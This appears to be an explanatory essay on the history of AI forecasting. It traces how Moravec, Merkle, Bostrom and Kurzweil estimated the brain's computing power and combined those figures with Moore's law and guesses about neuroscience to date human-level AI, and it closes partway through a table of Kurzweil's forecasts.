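# The brain as a design to copy and as a measure of computing power in AI forecasting

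## Two ways to use the brain in a forecast

AI forecasting means estimating when machines will reach a given level of ability. Much of it concerns general AI, also called human-level AI, which usually means a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. For most of the field's history, the human brain was the only known system with general intelligence, so forecasters turned to it for evidence about when general AI would arrive. Some treated the brain as a design that engineers would have to understand and copy, others used it as a rough measure of how much calculation intelligence needs, and many did both.

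In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published an estimate of the brain's computing power based on the retina. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined such estimates with guesses about the progress of neuroscience. From 2012 deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, became the main method in AI. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used figures for the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a powerful AI system, and forecasters have argued over such estimates since.

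### The two claims

The blueprint use treats the brain as a design to copy. As a claim about dates, it holds that general AI requires knowledge of how the brain works, and so will arrive when neuroscience has supplied that knowledge. The US National Academy of Engineering came close to this view in February 2008, when it put "reverse-engineer the brain" on a list of 14 grand challenges for the century. *Reverse-engineer the brain* (Modha 2008) reproduces the academy's explanation, which blamed the slow progress of general-purpose AI partly on designers who had paid little attention to real brains. The academy compared them to aeronautical engineers who had approached flying without learning much from birds. But those engineers succeeded, so the comparison works against the academy's point. The academy also said only that brains "may offer the best guide" to building artificial ones, which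 is weaker than saying that no other guide will do.

The strict claim is false if engineers build general AI while neuroscientists still cannot explain how the brain produces intelligence. If neuroscientists found the explanation but no general AI followed for decades, the claim would not help predict when general AI will arrive.

Forecasters who use the brain as a benchmark take only a quantity from it. They estimate how much computation the brain does, project the falling price of computing to find when that much will be affordable, and expect general AI to become feasible at about that time. About half of the published analyses that Grace (2015) collected in *How AI timelines are estimated* extrapolated computer hardware, usually to some notion of human equivalence.

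This claim could be wrong in two ways. General AI might need far less computation than the brain figure and arrive early, or affordable machines might pass the figure without bringing general AI any closer. The word "feasible" makes the claim harder to refute in the second case, because a machine can be feasible for years before anyone builds it. A fair test therefore needs a stated figure, a stated price, and a limit on the delay.

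### Neurons, operations and Moore's law

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes the basic mechanism. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires, and a brief electrical spike travels down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other cells. There the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists summarise the size of that effect in a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the history of activity in the two cells.

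An artificial neural network is a computer program that loosely resembles this arrangement. Each of its units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a value computed from the total. Training sets the weights. For each of a great many examples, the program makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The standard way to calculate these changes is backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through the network.

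In AI forecasting, compute means the amount of calculation that an AI system uses or has available. The usual unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. When Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, he means that a computer of that speed could do the brain's tasks given the right software, which might be very hard to create. This does not require neurons to do anything like arithmetic. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. In real machines, memory or data movement is often the first limit.

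To turn a figure for the brain into a date, forecasters relied on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. People later applied the name to processor speed as well, with whatever doubling time seemed current. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) suggested reading the law as a statement about computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which is the version needed to forecast affordable computation. The doubling time matters a good deal. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies computing power by about 1,000, every 18 months by about 100, and every 24 months by 32.

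The same arithmetic shows why a loose benchmark is hard to refute. Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, which is a factor of 10,000. Growth by that factor takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 20 years at 18 months each. A forecast that used the whole range would therefore have a window about two decades wide, before adding any other source of uncertainty.

### Running compute and training compute

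A benchmark can estimate either the compute needed to run a finished system or the compute needed to train it. Running compute is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total FLOP used while the system learns.

Training a system can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as many. On a chip running at a full speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which cost around $10,000 in 2020, classifying the picture would take a ten-thousandth of a second and training the network would take about 28 hours. Training takes longer because it involves running the system again and again. For example, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, learned from about 5 million games against itself.

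Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the compute needed to run a program that does what a brain does. Their figures help estimate when a machine could do this if somebody already had the program. Critics answered that hardware is useless without software, and both men accepted the point and offered further arguments to address it. Cotra's report applied the benchmark to training compute instead. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so an estimate of training compute already includes part of the difficulty of the software. But the forecaster then has to assume that some available training method will produce the ability in question at a large enough scale, which a brain figure alone cannot establish.

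### Three grades of copying

People have meant quite different things by copying the brain, and evidence against one version may not apply to another. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described a spectrum from the wholly unnatural techniques of early AI to the closest possible imitation of a brain.

Whole brain emulation is the most imitative approach, because it copies one particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) outlines the procedure, which is to scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer powerful enough for the model to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The paper uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and "simulation" for one that reproduces only some of the brain's properties.

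Emulation copies the brain's design but requires little insight into why a brain is intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could learn in detail how the parts connect, and which local rules change the brain's state from moment to moment, without knowing how the parts produce intelligence. Nobody knows how much detail would suffice. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from blocks of high-level information processing down to quantum interactions inside molecules. Emulating the brain at a finer level requires less understanding but more computing power. At a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007, most participants guessed that emulation would need something between a network of individually modelled firing neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell. That would require scans that resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Emulation is infeasible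 if there is no level below which a modeller can safely ignore the detail.

Reverse engineering the brain requires less detail and more understanding. Researchers work out the principles by which the brain operates and build a new machine on them, without modelling any actual brain. In 1998, Bostrom listed what this would take: the brain's learning rules, of which there might be only two or three, the initial structure of an infant's brain, and a rich stream of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already provide. The project would be far harder if genes specified a separate and intricate structure for every mental ability. Bostrom doubted that they do, partly because the young cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is so adaptable. In one experiment, researchers replaced the normal input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets with visual input, and the region became sensitive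 to visual features. Reverse engineering is the grade that fits the blueprint claim most exactly, since the date of general AI would depend directly on the growth of understanding.

Engineers can also borrow single ideas from the brain. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom noted that researchers already knew the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement (from reward), and processes perception in a hierarchy. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, a type of neural network that became standard in image recognition. A forecast that general AI will owe something to the brain will almost certainly come true, but it hardly constrains the date, because engineers can use ideas that have been in textbooks for decades without waiting for new discoveries in neuroscience.

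Opinion was still divided over these possibilities in 2011. That January, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, asked conference participants how closely the first human-level machine would resemble the brain. Eight of the 32 who answered expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation. The other options were a machine substantially inspired by biology and a completely artificial one, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird.

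### Why the two claims are independent

Neither claim implies the other. If general AI needs about as much computation as the brain performs, its design might still have nothing else in common with the brain. If engineers do have to copy the brain, the copy could need much more computation than the benchmark figure, because the computer must calculate in detail what the cells do by chemistry. It could also need less. Bostrom expected that once researchers understood a module of 1,000 neurons, they could replace it with something that needs less computation than simulating all 1,000. Knowledge of the brain can therefore change the benchmark figure.

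Some people used the brain as a measure of computing power or as a design to copy, but not both. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power", but he had little interest in copying the brain's design. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange that opens with objections from the economist Hanson (1998), Moravec argued that the brain is stuck with masses of very slow components. Robots have fast processors, and he thought they would do better with methods of control and learning other than neural networks. The National Academy of Engineering leaned towards copying the design. In the text that Modha reproduced, it described the obstacle as a lack of tools for deciphering how nerve cells communicate, and it gave no figure for the computing power required.

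John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, rejected both claims. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also called it fallacious to favour neural networks because animals have them, since engineers can use designs that evolution cannot reach. He allowed that the shortest path to AI might include a million-fold increase in computing power. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he still held that the computers of the 1970s would have been fast enough if anyone had known how to program them.

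Kurzweil and Bostrom, by contrast, held both claims, as did many other forecasters before 2012. A hardware estimate gave them no date for the software, and the brain seemed the best basis for one. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient," as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and looked to reverse-engineering the brain for the rest. In Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he estimated that $1,000 would buy enough hardware by around 2020 and that effective models of most of the brain would exist about five years later. On this view, general AI can't arrive until both are available.

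The other sources of software looked weak at the time. Bostrom considered CYC, an encyclopedia-like database that people had been filling by hand with facts and rules for over a decade, and doubted that it would persuade any sceptic. He wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training times rose dramatically as networks grew. Neuroscience, by comparison, was visibly advancing. Kurzweil believed that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, so he extrapolated it much as he did chips. The case for holding both claims therefore depended heavily on the judgement that backpropagation would not scale. A forecaster who came to think that backpropagation would scale could drop the blueprint claim and keep the benchmark, but the estimate would then have to include training compute as well as running compute.

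## 1988 to 1998: Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew out of his work on robot vision. In the early 1970s he was writing programs that judged depth by comparing camera images from different viewpoints. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, could not do even this in real time. It ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. Matching a whole nervous system would clearly take much more computing power, and he tried to work out how much.

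Moravec first compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and got about 10¹² operations per second. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he then made an estimate from vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image ten times a second, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations per second. A carefully written program on the PDP-10 took about 160 seconds to do one, so the computer was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. In the mid-1980s he redid the calculation with the retina, the nervous tissue whose job he could describe most exactly.

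### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in brightness across one small patch of the image or over time. In effect the retina detects edges and movement at a million points. Robot vision software already did the same with video images, so Moravec could count the instructions a computer needs to match a known amount of nerve tissue.

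Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the full calculation. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the million detections the retina makes in each image would take 100 million instructions. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain. Bostrom used this figure in his forecast, and Carlsmith reassessed the retina method in his 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy.

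The last multiplication is the weakest step because it assumes that every part of the brain does as much useful computation for its size as the retina does. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The size ratio was also imprecise. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain is at least 30,000 times larger. A ratio of 100,000 requires a retina with less than a third of that maximum volume.

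Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the close match as support for his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If his figure for the brain had been ten times larger, he could have called an efficiency of 1/300 just as plausible, so the check constrains the estimate very little.

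### The 1988 figure and its dates

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), a book about the future of robots, used the same method as his 1998 paper but gave a figure ten times lower. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) restated the result as a billion computations per second for the retina and ten trillion (10¹³) for the whole brain. The 1988 and 1998 estimates differ only in how they scale from the retina to the brain. Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had first scaled by neuron count and later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The earlier estimate implies a ratio of 10,000 between brain and retina. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000, so in 1988 he must have used other counts or adjusted the result.

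Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, objected to the use of volume. He put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina by neuron count and concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small. But this smaller multiplier gives a lower result, between 10¹² and 10¹³. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximise useful computation per unit of volume. He agreed that the retina is untypical but could not say which way this biased the result. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision matters greatly for survival, so evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average tissue, which would make his figure for the brain too high. The figure would be too low if evolution found better solutions where it did not need transparency.

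Moravec attached his estimates to machines at particular prices, and the dates depend on which machine he meant:

| Forecast | Needed for a human equivalent (operations per second) | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | about 10¹² | $1 million of processors | about 1986 |
| 1988 book | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 book | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
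| 1998 paper | 10¹⁴ | home computer | before 2030 |

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes an imaginary dialogue in which the Moravec of 1988 projects strong AI for about 2010. Commenters who went back to the book disputed this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted the sentence giving both of the book's dates, which are for computers of the required speed. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to a passage on "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, and read it as a forecast of computing power on a personal computer. So 2010 was only the date for the supercomputer. In 2004 Moravec recalled predicting a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The price differs from the book's, but this prediction also concerns affordable hardware. Correcting the date does not answer Yudkowsky's wider criticism that such estimates cannot date AI without knowledge of the software.

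The supercomputer forecast came true early. Moravec reported in 2004 that several machines had passed 10 trillion operations per second, and that Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. As he had expected, nobody used these machines for robotics. In his 1998 paper he had asked why anyone would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000.

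According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, personal computers reached a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, a millionfold short of his figure for the brain. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings. They would be complete in 2037 at the two-year doubling time he reported for the decades after the war, in 2027 at the 18 months of the 1980s, and in 2017 at the 12 months of the late 1990s. His forecast for the 2020s therefore did not require the fastest rate to continue. In a 1988 passage that Lukas Finnveden quoted under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec also noted that a thousandfold error in the ratio of neurons to computations would shift the arrival of intelligent machines by only 20 years.

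### An estimate from the brain's energy use

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's computing power without using the retina. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) divides the power the brain uses by the energy of one basic event, a nerve impulse travelling one millimetre. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges the fibre's membrane, which stores electrical charge, and the cell then recharges it. For a small fibre, the stored energy is ½CV², where the capacitance C is about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage V is about 0.11 volts, which gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

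The brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle allowed 10 of these for useful computation, which could power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he noted that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A synapse takes about one millisecond, so the signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in a row as it travels about 100 millimetres from the eye to the back of the brain and beyond. That is one synapse per millimetre, or about one per jump, so the limit is also about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second. Merkle considered this an upper bound because larger fibres and fibres without a sheath use more energy.

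Merkle also multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁶, and his own version of the retina calculation gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. He concluded that the brain's raw power lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. Merkle's energy figure is 20 times Moravec's 1998 estimate, which is close for methods that share almost no data. However, Merkle put a ceiling on the number of signals the brain can send, while Moravec counted the instructions needed to reproduce the results of those signals. Sandberg's estimate, also 10¹⁶, was closer in kind to Merkle's because it counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex. Moravec rejected that kind of count because he thought the final computation was what mattered, and how much useful computation a given number of signals achieves depends greatly on the wiring.

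### Why computing power would set the pace

Moravec's hardware forecast could date the arrival of AI only if hardware limited AI progress. His evidence for this limit came mostly from robot vision. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, track complicated grey patches with 10 MIPS, and follow a road with 100 MIPS. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter. He based the last figure on demonstrations that took about an hour at 10 MIPS and would take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

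Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, because researchers had less money to spend on each machine as computing got cheaper. They went from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, with about the same power at each step. After 1990 the price of their machines stopped falling and the power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In 1980 a robot cart at Stanford needed five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. By the late 1990s experimental vehicles were driving themselves across the country.

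Many AI researchers thought 1 MIPS was enough because their reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. Moravec argued in 1991 that this comparison was misleading because people are poor at formal reasoning, a recent skill, while hundreds of millions of years of evolution have made animals very good at seeing and moving. He estimated that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception.

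Robot performance improved with computer speed, and Moravec argued that the software got better because faster computers let programs learn. When common computers reached 10 MIPS, the good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built feature detectors. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and later the best programs learned everything that way. Sphinx II, a speech recognition program from Carnegie Mellon University, learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. In these cases more computing power reduced how much programmers had to know in advance, which is the strongest part of the argument that hardware sets the pace of progress.

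### Function without wiring

Moravec copied what the retina does and ignored how its cells are connected. His estimate for the whole brain comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said is probably too few to simulate a neuron that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of groups of about 1,000 neurons.

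In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) noted that programs imitating the brain's function in larger pieces would run on less hardware but be harder to invent, the same trade-off as in emulation. His estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second therefore applies to one level of detail, the level at which engineers already had working programs for one small piece of the brain.

Moravec did not expect copying the brain's wiring to be the first route to human-level machines. In 1991 he called direct imitation of nervous systems very slow, partly because examining a working brain is so tedious, although he welcomed occasional "peeks" at biology. In 2000 he thought researchers might be able to simulate entire animal nervous systems within decades, but would understand the results too slowly to reach human-level machines first this way. His own plan followed evolution. Robots would progress through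 stages with roughly the abilities of lizards, mice, monkeys and humans, at 5,000, 100,000, 5 million and 100 million MIPS. Companies would sell useful machines at each stage, and this would pay for the next.

Moravec also foresaw that training would be separate from use. His 1998 paper describes factory computers, perhaps supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, processing large training sets under human supervision. Animals have to learn individually, but manufacturers would copy the resulting programs and settings into large numbers of robots with modest processors. For a robot running at the full 10¹⁴ instructions per second, the factory computer would run at 10¹⁷, and a year of training would use about 3 × 10²⁴ instructions. Moravec did not make this calculation. He based his date for AI on the computing power needed to run it, even though he expected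 training to need far more.

### Hardware without software

The objection about software is as old as Moravec's argument. McCarthy pointed out that if Moravec's 1976 numbers were right, a PDP-10 could process one picture as fully as the visual system does in about 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy thought Moravec should be able to show the brute-force solution working slowly. Nobody could do this, which suggests that programmers did not know what to compute. The 1998 paper partly answers the objection by arguing that memories were too small and research careers too short for very slow experiments.

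In 1998 Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the fastest machine available to any researcher, Moravec had to show that the speed of that machine had also stalled before 1990. Moravec answered that AI research had never had enough money for supercomputers and that its specialised machines had helped little. In 1992, for example, he got only about 40 MIPS from a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, while the computer on his desk gave 20.

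Hanson also objected to the choice of chess, vision and speech as examples. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to depend on processor speed. These researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on knowledge, and they blamed slow progress on how much their programs had to know. Faster computers will improve the fields that depend on speed, but those improvements are little evidence about the others. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious, and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether that knowledge would also accumulate as fast as hardware improved, Moravec said that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight, but that under existing conditions computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

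Moravec then made a small model of his view. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. The price of computing halves every year, so the computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the employer fires half the researchers and spends the money on computers, the rest have enough power in year 19. If it keeps only ten, they have enough in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model left out how many trials AI would take and how the number of researchers affects the rate. If enlarging a team had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap, then hire millions of people.

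Affordable hardware would give a date for AI only if enough people spent the intervening years experimenting, and Moravec had no measured trend for that work. He argued that trial and error could succeed because evolution had produced intelligence with no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. That is a reason to think a search can work, but it does not show how long engineers would need. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, similarly wrote that speed was only one necessary condition. He was discussing the fifth generation project, which had promised machines that drew logical inferences very fast and had achieved little.

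Moravec's dates for AI itself shifted accordingly. In 1991 he expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040. In the 1998 exchange he mentioned in passing that he was working towards "AI around 2020". He expected cheap computers to become fast enough during the 2020s, so this date left almost no time to develop the software on them.

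## 1997 to 2010: Forecasts that relied on both uses

Moravec had a trend for hardware but none for software, which he expected to come from trial and error. Between 1997 and 2010 Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, published forecasts that tried to account for both hardware and software. All three considered how soon computers would be powerful enough, and Bostrom and Kurzweil used the brain's computing power as the threshold. For the software, Bostrom and Kurzweil expected neuroscience to supply the main principles by which the brain works, while Legg expected it to supply only some.

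### Bostrom's range for the hardware

Bostrom wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1997 and published it the next year. Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses each. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and each signal carries about 5 bits of information. Counting one operation per bit, the total is:

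10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷ and treated it as an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the noise, which makes much of the traffic redundant. For the lower limit he used Moravec's retina figure of 10¹⁴. He saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than the cortex. If anything, he expected it to be less redundant, because detecting edges is a simple task that evolution and learning have probably optimised more thoroughly than higher thought.

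The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take about six doublings, or six years if computing power doubles every 12 months and nine if it doubles every 18. Bostrom gave the dates as 2004 and 2008. Reaching 2.5 × 10¹⁷ would take a little over 17 doublings, and he gave 2015 and 2024. These later dates fit the unrounded product, since the rounded figure of 10¹⁷ would have given about 2014 and 2022.

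As with Moravec's estimate, an error in the count would not move these dates much. Bostrom found that simulating the timing of signals to one millisecond instead of ten would need ten times the computing power but add only three to five years. He also concluded that speed would run short before memory, because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, while a synapse probably stores about a byte but handles hundreds of operations per second.

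Bostrom acknowledged two other weaknesses in the dates. They were for the fastest supercomputers in the world, and he allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as fast. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power more than about 15 years ahead, and both of his dates for the upper limit were further off than that.

Another problem with the lower limit was that it depended on neuroscience, so the early hardware date relied on the brain as a design to copy as well as a measure of computing power. Moravec's figure assumes efficient programs that stand in for groups of about 1,000 neurons, and nobody knew how to write these for the cortex. Bostrom wrote that the knowledge might be available by 2004 to 2008 and referred readers to his discussion of software, but there he estimated about 2012. He also noted that researchers might not find these programs until they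 had built a whole artificial brain, too late to help with the first one.

### Bostrom's guess about neuroscience

Bostrom wanted a machine that learns as a child does, so he needed a learning method. He doubted that backpropagation would work, partly because it "doesn't scale well" and partly because it requires the size and direction of the error for every output of the network. He could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few well-defined tasks.

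He found Hebbian learning more realistic. In this method, a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. It works without being given correct answers, and he thought it might scale better. But nobody had explained how it could produce everything a brain learns, such as structured long-term memories. He therefore expected researchers to add learning from reward and perhaps other, undiscovered rules, which they would most naturally look for in neuroscience.

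Bostrom thought the amount left to discover might be small. Young brains can often recover from damage to the cortex because other areas take over the lost function, and people who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across its regions and even across species. The evolution that took humans beyond other animals was brief, so it cannot have added much detailed content to the new parts of the brain. He considered the objection that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no comparable language or abstract understanding. He replied that the cause could be simple, such as the lack of an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships.

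These arguments concern how much there is to learn, not how fast anyone will learn it. Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that researchers would need 15 years, until 2012, to learn the brain's basic principles well enough to use them on a computer. He did not expect a complete understanding of the brain by then. He supported the guess by noting that computational neuroscience had hardly existed 15 years earlier, in 1982, and that better instruments were on the way, including electrodes that record from many neurons at once. He had a starting point, a target and a growth rate for hardware, but none of these for neuroscience.

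Bostrom used these dates to make a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Neuroscience mattered most at the early end of that period. If the brain's principles were known by 2012 and laboratories soon had hardware at the lower limit of his estimate of the brain's computing power, human-level AI could arrive in the 2010s. Hardware better explains the late end, because his slowest hardware date, 2024, plus ten years for AI laboratories to catch up, gives 2034. Bostrom did not present the sum this way, but on these figures understanding the brain's principles could have taken 20 years longer without changing the end of the period.

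Bostrom added four postscripts over the following decade, and the hardware part of his forecast held up well. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so supercomputers had passed the lower limit within the period he predicted. He also reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he explained that he had meant only to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50%. He never revised his guess of 2012, though he remarked in 2005 that neuroscience was advancing rapidly. AI did change direction in 2012, but towards large networks trained with backpropagation.

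The 2005 postscript also shows how much more computing power a more faithful copy would need. The Blue Brain project had just begun in Switzerland, with plans to simulate 10,000 cortical neurons in fine detail at 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, roughly 100 times his upper limit. His result fits a brain of 10¹⁰ neurons. With the 10¹¹ neurons he had assumed in 1997, it would be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. His upper limit therefore applies only to simulations that ignore most of what happens inside a neuron.

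### Kurzweil's two exponentials

Kurzweil's forecast has the same parts as Bostrom's, but he put the hardware and the software on similar exponential curves. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He then fitted a curve to 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On this curve, $1,000 buys the following number of calculations per second in year *y*:

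10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ for the year 2000 and reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ late in 2023. The exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time gets shorter. Kurzweil estimated it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001.

For the years from 2000, Kurzweil's formula counted only the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he assumed were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, particularly on special circuits. He equated a factor of 100 with about six years of progress, so a forecast for ordinary computing would have given a date of about 2029. In 2005 he lowered the requirement to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach in 2020.

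In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that about 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough for a functional equivalent of every brain region, and about 10¹⁹ for a simulation of individual neurons. He expected the functional equivalent to come first. He cited Lloyd Watts's software, which locates and identifies sounds and is modeled on five parallel pathways of the human auditory system. According to Kurzweil, efficient simulations of this kind needed about 1,000 times less computation than the theoretical capacity of the neurons they replaced. As with Bostrom, the lower hardware figure applies only if reverse engineering succeeds. If engineers had to simulate every neuron instead, the extra factor of 1,000 would add about ten years, assuming computing power doubled every year.

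For software, Kurzweil proposed to "tap into the blueprint" of the brain. Researchers could slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and scan each one, and he mentioned a plan to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. He thought the most practical way to capture every important detail was to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries, which he expected to be possible by about 2030. Researchers would then work out how each region computes and write programs that do the same. To show that researchers could model neurons, he cited an experiment in San Diego that connected electronic neurons to those of spiny lobsters. The mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as a purely biological one. The experiment is evidence that a model can stand in for a few neurons, but much weaker evidence that anyone will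 learn how billions of neurons produce thought.

In an interview excerpted by Econlib (2005), Kurzweil said that machines would match human intelligence after the brain's methods were fully understood. He told Computerwoche that it was conservative to expect accurate, detailed simulations of every brain region by the late 2020s, because the amount of data about the brain was doubling every year. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge who converses by text tries to tell a machine from a person.

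| What Kurzweil forecast | Date | Use of the brain behind the date |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with the brain's computing power | 2010 | Benchmark |
| $1,000 computer with the brain's computing power | 2020 to 2023 | Benchmark |
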